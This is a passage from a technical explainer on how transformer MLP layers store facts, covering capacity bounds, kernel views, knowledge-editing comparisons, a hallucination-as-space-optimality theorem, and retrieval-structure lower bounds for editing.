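| Random, best matrix | Every answer right | About 630,000 |
| Random, trained matrix | Right answer in the top 1% for nearly every fact | About 2 million |

The last row comes from another result by Barnfield and colleagues, for a matrix trained to score each right answer above the average of its strongest competitors. The top 1% of two million answers still includes 20,000 answers. However, an MLP layer in the middle of a model doesn't have to produce the final answer, because later layers can refine its output.

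At the limit of 630,000 facts, the matrix uses about 27 weights per fact. Choosing one of 630,000 answers takes about 19 bits, so the matrix stores 0.72 bits per weight, and the formula gives the same figure for every size of matrix. The logarithm is unavoidable because the weights need a different setting for each set of facts they might store. If each weight has $b$ bits, then $P$ weights have at most $2^{bP}$ settings. There are $n^n$ ways to assign one of $n$ answers to each of $n$ keys, so a memory that can store any of these assignments needs at least $n\log_2 n/b$ weights.

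These figures are approximate because the theorem describes the limit of very large memories. Barnfield and colleagues trained matrices of seven sizes and found that they held more facts than the formula predicts. They conjecture a more accurate threshold of $d^2=n(2\ln n-3\ln\ln n)$, which would raise the estimate from 630,000 facts to about 860,000. The theorem also simplifies the facts, which matters more. It assumes that each fact has its own answer and that the keys are independent, whereas a language model probably has similar keys for similar subjects.

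### From a matrix to an MLP

An MLP has two advantages over a single square matrix. It usually has more neurons than its input has dimensions, and its nonlinear function can shrink small overlaps. In the MLP that Nichani and colleagues construct, the first matrix is random and the second is chosen so that the output for key $k_i$ is approximately

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i)^p$$

for some whole number $p$. The power leaves the signal unchanged, because the overlap of a key with itself is 1. But an overlap of 1/64, which is typical of random keys in 4,096 dimensions, shrinks to 1/4,096 when squared. An MLP with $m$ neurons can store about $md$ facts in this way, again up to powers of the logarithm. When they trained small matrices and MLPs to recall at least 99% of the stored pairs, the capacities grew with $d^2$ and $md$ respectively, as predicted.

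A transformer can also store the facts in its attention weights instead of its MLP. Nichani and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and then give the answer. They proved that it can answer every question if it has either enough attention weights or enough MLP weights to store the facts. Storing them in the MLP also requires at least about as many neurons as there are facts that share the most common answer.

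Garcia and colleagues saw signs of this flexibility in training. They inserted a frozen MLP that already stored a set of facts into a one-layer transformer, then trained the attention around it. The transformer seemed to store two to eight times as many facts when they tested it on the original set as when they first swapped in an MLP storing new facts and tested it on those, probably because the attention weights had memorized some of the original facts.

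*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, from largely the same group, that is closer to a retrieval structure. A random projection first compresses each answer to a code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. The MLP's hidden layer then has to return the right code for every key, and a final matrix expands the code into a vector that matches the right answer best. The hidden layer's weights are set by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per key for each number in the code. Dense retrieval structures are built from the same kind of system, and neither design needs to store a list of keys. The random projection applies only to the answers, so this MLP is a sketch only on the output side.

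The size of the MLP in this design depends on how easily a linear readout can tell the answers apart. Dugan and colleagues measure this by the smallest normalized margin between the best possible output for one answer and any competing answer. For a fixed number of facts, this measure explained more than 97% of the variation in required size, for both constructed and trained MLPs. Closely packed answers therefore require a larger MLP even when the keys are well separated.

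### MLPs as kernel memories

Garcia and colleagues rewrite an MLP as a sum of stored examples in a few lines of algebra. Let $\phi(x)$ be the neuron activations for input $x$, so that the MLP's output is $W_{\text{down}}\,\phi(x)$. Choose $F$ inputs $x_i$ and let $y_i$ be the MLP's outputs for them. The average outer product of outputs and activations is

$$\frac1F\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}=W_{\text{down}}\,\hat\Sigma,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1F\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}.$$

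Multiplying by the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ gives back $W_{\text{down}}$ exactly. For any input $z$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=\frac1F\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i,z),\qquad K(x,z)=\phi(x)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z).$$

The function $K$ is a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, so the output is a sum of the stored outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. This only requires that the chosen inputs vary enough for $\hat\Sigma$ to have an inverse. Even an untrained MLP with random weights can meet this requirement.

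The same kernel appears in ROME. Multiplying a new input's key by the row that ROME adds to the layer, $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, gives $K$ for the edited subject and that input, except that $C$ comes from a sample of Wikipedia text. In this description, the overlap that causes crosstalk between two facts also determines how much an edit to one affects the other.

To find out how many facts an MLP can hold, Garcia and colleagues then build one whose kernel is simple enough to analyse. It approximates the quadratic kernel $(x\cdot z)^2$, the squared dot product of two inputs. Computing that kernel exactly would take on the order of $d^2$ neurons, one for each pair of input entries. Their MLP instead uses $m$ neurons, and neuron $r$ multiplies two random projections of the input, $(a_r\cdot x)(g_r\cdot x)$. Multiplying each neuron's activations on $x$ and $z$ and averaging over the neurons gives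 an unbiased estimate of $(x\cdot z)^2$, with an error of about $1/\sqrt m$. The second matrix is the sum of outer products of the values and these activations.

The first part of this MLP is literally a sketch, because it compresses a large space with random numbers chosen without looking at the facts and still allows an estimate of the original quantity. Each fact activates nearly all the neurons, as in a dense random projection, whereas a Bloom filter uses only a few cells per fact. The compression error is substantial at ordinary sizes. With 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 neurons, the squared overlap of two random keys is about 1/4,096, while the error of the estimate is about 1/128, or 32 times as large. The overlaps between stored facts therefore come mostly from the sketch, and the keys behave like random vectors with $m$ entries.

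The size of the crosstalk follows from this. Each of the $F$ stored facts contributes a key overlap of about $1/\sqrt m$ times a value overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. Random signs and the search for the worst case across all facts add a factor of $\sqrt{F\log F}$. Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest decoding margin, with random keys and values, is at least

$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}},$$

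where $C$ is a constant. The margin stays positive as long as $md$ grows in proportion to $F\log F$, which matches the counting argument. They also show that no other kernel with $m$ features can reduce the crosstalk much further, apart from logarithmic factors. In experiments with random vectors, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the smallest margin.

Real keys and values aren't random, so the general version of the bound includes four corrections:

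$$C\,S-P\,\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}.$$

Here $S$ is the strength of the signal, and $P$ is the product of three penalties: the key crowding $P_{\text{key}}$, a similar measure for values, and an alignment penalty. The alignment penalty is large when the facts a query partly activates also have answers that compete with the right answer, as might happen with two brothers who have similar keys and similar birth years. The number of weights needed grows with the square of $P$, so doubling the key crowding quadruples the size of the MLP if nothing else changes.

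Garcia and colleagues tested the general bound by pushing the keys and values of 128 facts towards a common direction. The bound explained at least 95% of the variation in the smallest margin. In a separate test with crowded keys and values, the purely random construction did not reliably maintain its predicted capacity. A version that corrects for correlations among the neurons did much better. When the data are clustered, a memory that adapts to them can therefore use many fewer weights than a sketch that ignores them.

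They also tested their construction on vectors from a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in its middle layer at 500,000 positions in Wikipedia text, then used samples of these pairs as keys and values. The margins and the capacity followed the predicted pattern. This shows that vectors from a real model aren't too crowded for such a memory. The experiment doesn't test how Qwen's own MLP stores facts, because it replaced that MLP with a constructed one and the recorded pairs came from arbitrary positions in text.

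Inside a transformer, an MLP can fail to recall a fact that has a small positive margin, because attention mixes some irrelevant material into the key and the MLP receives a slightly wrong query. In a test with 2,048 facts, Garcia and colleagues found that MLPs with small positive margins recalled every fact when they received exact keys but missed some inside the transformer.

Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off. They varied how strongly they spread out crowded embeddings before training an MLP on them. Stronger spreading let the MLP store more facts, but it also made the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, and a transformer could then retrieve a smaller share of those facts.

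### Replacing the whole memory

If an MLP is close to full, changing one fact without disturbing others should be difficult. Garcia and colleagues tested such a case and found that replacing the whole MLP far outperformed AlphaEdit. Their one-layer transformer stored 16,384 pairs of books and authors in an MLP with 512 neurons, or 32 facts per neuron. They gave 2%, 5% or 10% of the books new authors, then compared MLP replacement against AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged in every case. The table gives the share of correct answers on edited facts (efficacy) and on facts that should stay the same (specificity).

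| Method | Efficacy, 2% edited | Specificity, 2% edited | Efficacy, 10% edited | Specificity, 10% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swap | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 89.6% | 98.1% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| MEMIT | 64.3% | 99.0% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.9% | 83.4% | 0.1% |

ROME stored nearly all the new authors when 2% of the facts changed, but it destroyed almost everything else. MEMIT preserved the old facts, but it stored almost none of the new ones when 10% were edited. AlphaEdit fell between them. Every method succeeded almost as often on reworded prompts as on the original wording.

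These methods could hardly edit some facts without damaging others because the activations of the thousands of facts to be preserved almost certainly span all 512 dimensions of the hidden layer. In that case, any change to the output matrix alters the output for at least some of those facts, and an edit avoids damage only if the alterations stay within the facts' margins. Training a new MLP avoids this constraint because it sets all the weights for all the facts at once.

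Another comparison fits this explanation. With 10% of the facts edited, the best combined score among the other methods rose from 0.550 to 0.847 when Garcia and colleagues used one of their constructed MLPs with 1,024 neurons. The larger MLP also had a different design, so the extra room may not account for the whole improvement.

The swap's success rules out lack of capacity as the cause of these failures, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about edits to a real language model. The transformer had a single layer, and the researchers removed some of its usual connections and froze parts of its attention so it would rely on the inserted MLP. Every fact concerned the same relation, each author had one book, and each title and name was a single token. A pretrained model may spread a fact over several layers, and changing one fact may require changes to others that follow from it. ROME's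 collapse came after hundreds of edits, so it doesn't show what a single edit would do.

### Whether training finds such memories

Even if a good memory exists, training may not find it. But Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent produces the plain sum of outer products if the training objective is simply to increase the scores of the right answers. With that objective, each fact adds the outer product of its value and key to the gradient.

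*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for next-token prediction, the usual training objective. If the input and output vectors stay fixed, then after any number of gradient steps, the matrix equals a multiple of its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products. At each step, a pair's contribution depends on how wrong the model's prediction still is. Training therefore stops strengthening facts that the model already predicts well, and it can subtract wrong associations, which the plain sum can't do. In a full language model, the keys also change during training, so the result doesn't carry over exactly.

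Crowded storage also makes learning harder. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, studied a one-layer transformer that has to pick out one marked token from a sequence of $L$ tokens and return the answer paired with it. The vocabulary has $V$ tokens with random vectors, and the training set has $N$ sequences. For a version without an MLP, they proved that one small gradient step followed by two large ones is enough if, up to logarithmic factors,

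$$d^2\gtrsim\max\left\{V,\;\frac{V^{2/3}L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right\}.$$

The first term is the familiar storage limit. The second comes from learning from noisy sequences, and it grows quickly with their length. With short sequences, the model learns as many pairs as it can store. When the sequences are about as long as the vocabulary and there is little data, the model needs about one dimension per token, so it loses the whole advantage of non-orthogonal keys.

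More data or more training recovers much of that advantage. In the experiments with long sequences, the number of weights grew as $V^{2.02}$ when $N$ was about $V\log V$, but only as $V^{1.42}$ when $N$ was about $V^{1.5}$. When Vural and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes through the data with Adam, a standard training algorithm, its capacity came close to the optimum even with the smaller dataset. The three-step theorem therefore understates what ordinary training can achieve, though a shortage of clear examples could still leave a real model well below its theoretical capacity.

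Trained MLPs can also store facts in fewer weights than the ones in the proofs. With random keys and values, the most compact construction by Garcia and colleagues needed about six to ten times as many weights as a trained MLP that stored the same number of facts. Training must therefore find a more efficient arrangement than any of these constructions, but the theorems don't identify it. They show that an MLP can store facts in heavily overlapping form at close to the best possible rate, and that gradient descent can produce such a memory in simple cases, but they don't show that the MLPs of pretrained language models work this way.

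## What compact storage costs in false answers and in editability

Information theory shows that a memory with too few bits makes errors, whether it is a hash table, a matrix or a trained network. Two groups of theorems matter for language models. One gives the memory needed to tell stored facts from plausible false claims, and the other gives the extra memory needed to change one stored value without damaging the rest.

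### Confident false answers

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that receives a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The $n$ facts are scattered at random among a far larger number of plausible claims, so no pattern sets them apart. A Bloom filter does the same task but answers only yes or no. A hallucination in this setting is a false positive, meaning a false claim that receives a high score.

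A common explanation of hallucination is that a model has to guess about facts missing from its training data. Guo and Li exclude that cause by counting every claim outside the $n$ facts as false. A model with enough memory could then avoid all errors by rejecting every claim it hadn't seen in training.

Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's scores on facts, and $\mu_N$ the distribution of its scores on false claims. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are a tiny share of all claims, the least memory that can produce these scores is about

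$$n\cdot \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)\ \text{bits},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)=\sum_x \mu_K(x)\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A model with no memory of the facts would score them like any other claims, and the divergence is the number of bits per fact needed to move their scores away from that default. "Memory" here means information about which claims are true, which can be much smaller than the model's file.

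The simplest case is a memory that gives yes-or-no answers. If it accepts every fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of false claims, the formula gives a minimum of $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact, which Larry Carter and others proved in 1978. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the minimum is 6.6 bits. A Bloom filter needs about 44% more, according to *Modern Minimal Perfect Hashing* (Lehmann, Mueller and colleagues, 2025).

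Forgetting some facts lowers the false-positive rate. With the same 6.6 bits per fact, rejecting 10% of the facts can reduce the rate from 1% to 0.4%, and rejecting half can reduce it to about one in 40,000. But the rate can't reach zero unless the memory also rejects every fact or its size grows without limit as the number of possible claims grows.

Guo and Li proved that a hashed memory can reach the limit for yes-or-no answers, though other designs may reach it too. In their construction, a hash function turns each claim into a random vector, and the memory stores one vector whose product with each fact's vector is zero. The arithmetic uses a finite set of $1/\varepsilon$ numbers, so a false claim also gives zero with probability $\varepsilon$. Finding the stored vector takes too long for practical use.

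### The best use of a small memory

Graded scores give a more surprising result. Guo and Li measure errors by log loss, the usual measure in training language models. A score of $x$ costs $-\ln x$ on a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ on a false claim, so a confident mistake is very expensive. One might expect a model with little memory to hedge by giving doubtful claims middling scores. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy is different, and that it is unique unless the permitted losses are so high that no memory is needed. Every fact gets the same high score $x^*$. Most false claims get a score of 0, but a share $q^*$ of them get exactly $x^*$. If the average loss is $\varepsilon_K$ on facts and $\varepsilon_N$ on false claims, then

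$$x^*=e^{-\varepsilon_K},\qquad q^*=\frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)},$$

and the memory needed per fact is $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits. The memory alone therefore fixes the share of false claims that look true. No threshold can remove them, because any threshold that rejects them also rejects every fact.

Suppose, for example, that a model must recognize 10,000 genuine serial numbers among all $10^{13}$ 13-digit numbers. An exact list would take about 31 bits per serial number. If the model has only 4 bits for each, at best it gives one false number in 16 the same score as the genuine ones. If training uses equal amounts of genuine and false numbers, 16 of every 17 training examples in the high-scoring group are genuine, so the score with the lowest loss is 16/17, or 94%. That confidence is right for the training examples, but 625 billion false numbers among all the possible ones also score 94%.

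With the same 4 bits per fact, the model could recognize only half of the genuine numbers and accept just one false number in 1,024. But it could not then tell the forgotten half from nearly all the false numbers. The best score it could give that whole group would be about 33%, and the total loss would be four times as high. Log loss is therefore lower when the model remembers every fact vaguely than when it remembers half of them well, but the vagueness produces confident false answers.

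Guo and Li tested this on two-layer transformers. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings. Guo and Li also varied the weight of errors on facts, from a quarter to eight times that of errors on other strings.

Some false strings scored as high as the facts. The scores corresponded to about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the models' losses, so training used memory almost as efficiently as possible. Putting more weight on facts improved recall, but it also gave more false strings high scores and reduced the information stored per fact. When the weight on facts was low, the scores of facts and false strings both spread out instead of gathering at the two points predicted by the theorem.

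The theorem assumes that facts are rare. In a further test, Guo and Li shrank the set of possible strings. The excess over the minimum rose from 12–17% when facts made up 3% of the set to 40–45% when they made up 30%.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model had to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identifiers). The false ISBNs had genuine prefixes and valid check digits. Across twelve runs, the model stored 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, and real ISBNs had no visible advantage over random numbers. In one ISBN run, it stored 3.44 bits per fact. Even if it had used that memory perfectly, about 9% of the false ISBNs would have looked as genuine as the real ones.

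Ordinary language models differ from these models in both training and use. Guo and Li trained theirs on labelled falsehoods, whereas pretraining consists mainly of predicting the next word of existing text. Real facts also have patterns, so a model can reject the claim that the Space Needle is in the Atlantic without storing anything about it. And people don't choose their questions at random from all possible claims.

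We also don't know how many bits a real model uses to store a given group of facts. Guo and Li argue that it is far fewer than the number of parameters would allow, because training methods discourage pure memorization, and because grammar and other regularities reduce the loss more, so they take up capacity first. Without knowing the number of bits, we can't use the theorem to predict how often a particular model will hallucinate.

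The result weakens one test of the sketch hypothesis, which is how confidently a model answers questions about things it never stored. When memory is tight, log loss rewards any system that can produce false answers for making them as confident as its true ones. A confident birthplace for an invented person therefore doesn't show by itself that a model hashes names.

### Why a packed memory is hard to edit

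Data structure researchers study a simple version of knowledge editing called value-dynamic retrieval. A structure stores a $b$-bit value for each of $n$ fixed keys, and the values may change. An update can use only the key, its new value and the current contents of the memory, not a separate list of the other keys.

A retrieval structure for $n$ keys with $b$-bit values that never change needs only $nb+o(n)$ bits, where $o(n)$ becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows. The values alone take $nb$ bits, so almost no space goes to the keys. *Tight Lower Bounds for Value-Dynamic Retrieval* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) gives a short construction. For one-bit values, the memory has $n$ one-bit cells, and a hash function assigns each key a random selection of them. The answer for a key is 1 if an odd number of its cells contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The builder finds the cell contents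 by solving $n$ equations, one per key. At least a quarter of hash functions give equations that have a solution whatever the values are, so the builder can try another hash function if the first fails.

A case with three landmarks and three cells shows why such a memory is hard to edit. Suppose the hash function has made these selections:

| Landmark | Cells that determine its answer |
|---|---|
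| Space Needle | 1 and 2 |
| Eiffel Tower | 2 and 3 |
| Big Ben | 1, 2 and 3 |

Flipping cell 1 changes the Space Needle's answer, but also Big Ben's. Flipping cell 2 changes all three answers. The only edit that changes just the Space Needle's answer is to flip cells 2 and 3 together, because the two flips cancel out for the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben. Cell 3 doesn't affect the Space Needle's answer, so a program couldn't find this edit from the Space Needle alone. It would also need a list of the other landmarks in the memory, which the memory doesn't contain.

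### An address for every key

The classical solution gives each key its own cell, with little overhead. A minimal perfect hash function maps $n$ known keys to the positions 1 to $n$ without collisions. It may return any of these positions for other inputs, so it doesn't have to store the keys. The values go into an array, and an update overwrites only the cell at the key's position.

One can find such a function by trying random ones. With ten keys, about one function in 2,756 gives every key a different position. With $n$ keys the chance is roughly $e^{-n}$, so the search takes about $e^n$ attempts. The memory stores only the number of the successful attempt, which takes about $n\log_2 e$ bits, or 1.44 bits per key.

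Lehmann and colleagues explain why no method can do much better. If there are $u$ possible keys, one function can avoid collisions on at most $(u/n)^n$ sets of $n$ keys, because each set must contain exactly one key that maps to each position. There are about $(eu/n)^n$ sets of $n$ keys in total when $u$ is much larger than $n$, so covering them all takes at least about $e^n$ functions. Identifying one of those functions takes 1.44 bits per key. The most compact practical constructions are within 0.1% of this limit and use searches much faster than trying functions at random.

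The whole structure takes $nb+n\log_2 e+o(n)$ bits. The address adds 9% to the size for 16-bit values, but more than doubles the size for one-bit values. For a long time it was unclear whether a better design could avoid this extra space. Hu and colleagues report that William Kuszmaul and Stefan Walzer proved in 2024 that changeable values need at least 0.16 extra bits per key, or 0.29 if the values are large. *Static Retrieval Revisited* (2025) describes that result as a gap between the space needed for fixed values and for changeable ones. *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (2025) listed the exact amount of extra space as an open problem.

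Hu and colleagues have proved that the full 1.44 bits are necessary if $b$ grows with $n$, however slowly, and there are far more possible keys than stored ones. For values of a fixed size, slightly fewer bits can be enough. Kuszmaul and Walzer showed that leaving some cells of the array empty reduces the number of bits needed to store the hash function, but this reduction shrinks quickly as the values get longer.

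### Why the cost is 1.44 bits

The proof has two cases, depending on what happens when someone updates a key that the memory never stored. In one, some unstored key can take a new value without corrupting any stored key, and a later query returns the new value correctly. The memory then has room for $n+1$ values, so it has at least $b$ spare bits. If the values are very large, this is already more than $1.44n$ bits.

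In the other, updating any unstored key corrupts at least one stored key. The memory then reveals something about which keys it stores, because stored keys never corrupt one another. Suppose someone has the memory and a random half of the stored keys. That person can simulate an update to every possible key and rule out those that corrupt a known one. On average, this rules out at least half of all possible keys, which makes each remaining stored key cheaper to identify by at least one bit. Adding up the savings as the stored keys become known one by one gives

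$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{n}{n-i+1}=\log_2\frac{n^n}{n!}\approx n\log_2 e.$$

The memory must therefore contain about 1.44 bits of information per key about the identity of its keys, in addition to the values.

When the values are smaller, one extra value takes up too little space for this argument to work, so Hu and colleagues apply it to batches of unstored keys. They count a batch as spare room if its keys can be given new values while corrupting slightly fewer stored keys than there are keys in the batch. If such a batch exists, the new values take up more space than the values they destroy. If none exists, every batch corrupts many stored keys, and the memory again reveals about 1.44 bits per key.

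Making only a few values changeable takes less extra memory in total, but more for each changeable key. Making all of a million values changeable takes 1.44 million extra bits, or 1.44 per key. If only one key in $k$ is changeable, Hu and colleagues prove that each of those $n/k$ keys needs extra bits proportional to $\log k$, because the memory also has to record which keys are changeable. Their construction uses a filter to narrow down the candidates, then a single bit to settle each one. To make 1,000 of the million values changeable, it needs about 15 extra bits for each of the 1,000, or 15,000 bits in total.

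Adding and removing keys takes more space than changing values. The table gives the extra space for each kind of change. The last two rows assume that there are at least $n^3$ possible keys but no more than some fixed power of $n$, and that values have at most about $\log n$ bits.

| What may change | Space needed beyond $nb$ bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Negligible compared with $n$ |
| The values of $n/k$ keys | Proportional to $(n/k)\log k$ |
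| All values | About $1.44n$ for large values |
| All values, and new keys may arrive | Between order $n$ and order $n\log\log n$, depending on $b$ |
| All values, and keys may arrive or leave | Proportional to $n\log\log n$ |

These bounds set no limit on query time. *Static Retrieval Revisited* shows that if each query may read only a fixed number of memory cells, even a structure that is never updated can need extra space proportional to $n$. This restriction matters less for an MLP layer because it normally uses all its weights for every token.

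### What the bounds mean for editing a network

Adding 1.44 bits per key enlarges a memory with long values only slightly. A $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix at the limit found by Barnfield and colleagues stores 630,000 facts, each with an answer of about 19 bits, so addresses for all of them would add less than 8% to the information stored. Compactness alone therefore doesn't make side effects unavoidable, because a memory only slightly larger than the minimum can allow edits with no side effects.

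A memory packed to the static limit has no room for those addresses. If the values are large and the memory has clearly less than 1.44 spare bits per key, no update method that uses only the memory can be correct for every set of keys and every sequence of edits. The theorem doesn't establish how often such a method would fail or how many values it would damage.

Someone who does have a list of the stored keys can avoid the problem by solving all the equations again. Garcia and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a whole MLP with one trained on a revised list of facts. ROME's matrix $C$ contains partial information about the keys but doesn't list individual facts, so ROME can reduce the average disturbance but can't protect every fact.

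Under these bounds, correcting a fact also differs from adding one. In an array with a minimal perfect hash function, an update for an unknown subject overwrites the value of whichever stored subject shares its position. Storing a short fingerprint of the key in each cell would catch most of these mistakes and let the memory reject most questions about unknown subjects. With 19-bit answers, keeping false acceptances to 1% would add about 6.6 bits per fact, compared with 1.44 bits for clean edits.

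None of this applies directly to language models, partly because their weights are highly redundant. Guo and Li's small transformers stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, although they trained with 16-bit numbers. The matrices they added to Qwen3.5-2B stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter. In principle, that leaves far more than 1.44 spare bits per fact, but a network may be unable to use much of this space because it computes with approximate numbers and reads its weights in a fixed way.

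Approximation can also make editing easier than the theorem suggests. Hu and colleagues require every stored value to be exactly right after every sequence of updates. A language model already gets some facts wrong before an edit, and a change that stays within a fact's decoding margin doesn't alter the model's answer.

Keys are less clearly separated in a language model than in the theorems, which treat them as unrelated items, each with one value. A model may receive many wordings of the same question, and a good edit should change the answer to all of them, along with any other answers that the new fact implies. Giving every wording its own cell would prevent unwanted changes, but editing one wording would then leave the answers to the others unchanged.

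The largest difference is that a programmer chooses a minimal perfect hash function so that each value can change on its own, while ordinary training only reduces prediction error on a body of text. That objective doesn't measure whether one fact can later be changed without affecting others. A network can therefore have plenty of spare capacity and still store its facts in a form that is hard to edit.

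## Networks trained on invented facts

Researchers can't tell how full a pretrained language model's memory is without a complete list of the facts in it. They can get around this by training a network only on facts they generate at random. They then know how much information the network had to store, and it can't work out the answers from general knowledge.

### Counting the bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people. A program gave each person a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. It then wrote these out in English, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so the same facts appeared in different wording. Apart from the name, each biography contains 47.6 bits of information.

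They calculated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. For example, choosing one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits. If a model has narrowed the choice to two equally likely cities, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the other 6.6 bits count as stored. Names also count toward the total, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data.

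Allen-Zhu and Li trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on invented biographies until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. Maximum storage was about 2 bits of information per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. A model learned nearly everything if the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The maximum stayed at about 2 bits when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the model's depth and width, the number of attributes, or the length and variety of the answers. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit.

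Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. To find how much of a sequence a model had memorized, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequence using the model's predictions, and subtracted this from 704. As they added sequences, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

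Training time probably explains part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. If the dataset were just large enough to fill their 6.9-million-parameter model, each sequence would have appeared about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each invented biography. The biographies also contain grammar and sentence patterns, which take up parameters but don't count as stored facts. Both bit estimates are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses the link between model size and factual knowledge to estimate how many parameters closed commercial models have.

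The numerical precision of the weights affects capacity less than one might expect. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits with almost no loss of capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models with no MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention can therefore store facts too, although it seems to learn them more slowly. In models that were nearly full, removing the last layer could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. This suggests that facts are spread over several layers, but the last layer may also help read out what earlier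 layers store.

### Why the ratio doesn't identify the memory

One would expect almost any efficient memory to store a constant number of bits per parameter. A Bloom filter stores 0.69 bits of useful information per bit of space if its designer adjusts the number of hash functions to the load. A retrieval structure for fixed values stores close to 1. Even a plain list with a separate entry for each fact holds twice as much in twice the space. Morris and colleagues note that research going back to the 1960s found that single-layer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks, can store up to 2 bits per parameter.

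In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, the blogger boristhebrave (2025) trained a small network on a random table of bits. It also reached about 2 bits per parameter, with the solution spread across all the neurons. The task resembled matrix sketching, but the blogger's best hand-built construction stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, so the trained network's method remained unexplained.

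The shape of the curve beyond the ceiling is more revealing, because an overfull Bloom filter holds less information than one with the right load. With $n$ items in $m$ bits of space and a false-positive rate of $\varepsilon$, a Bloom filter holds $(n/m)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of useful information per bit of space. If the number of hash functions is fixed, this falls from its peak of 0.69 to 0.58 with twice as many items, and to 0.26 with four times as many, because most queries then find only 1s.

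The networks that Morris and colleagues trained mostly stayed at their ceiling instead. In one model the total dropped for the two largest datasets, by about a fifth and by almost half, but the researchers expected it to recover with more training. The plateau is evidence against a sketch that keeps adding items to fixed locations. It fits a memory that training adjusts as a whole, which could still be a sketch whose settings suit the number of items it stores.

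The total doesn't show whether an overfull network loses some sequences entirely or stores all of them less well, so it can't distinguish literal hashing from the linear version.

### Beyond the ceiling

Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so even a full network can't do better than memorize them. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with text from web pages, where patterns help. Just before the dataset reached a model's capacity, adding more text made the model worse at predicting new text. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. This rise and fall in error is called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model generalizes when it can no longer store each passage separately and has to share information between them. An ordinary sketch just becomes less accurate as it fills.

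Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic had seen a similar change in a much simpler network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), they trained a network to compress 10,000 features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature was present in about one example in 1,000. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the plane defined by the two numbers, and the directions formed a regular polygon. With many, it gave directions to five of the features, arranged in a pentagon, and largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, the arrangement was messy and the error on new examples was highest.

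The polygon is an example of superposition without hashing. Training spaced the examples evenly around the circle, whereas a random hash function would have scattered them and put some almost in the same place. With perfectly precise arithmetic, the network could memorize any number of mutually orthogonal examples this way, even though neighbouring directions would overlap almost completely.

It is less clear that a full memory causes the switch from storing examples to storing features. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found that the network switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. The strength of weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, did not visibly affect when this happened. The results were less regular in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. Still, they suggest that the switch may depend on how often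 features repeat, as well as on how much space is left.

### When the embeddings can learn

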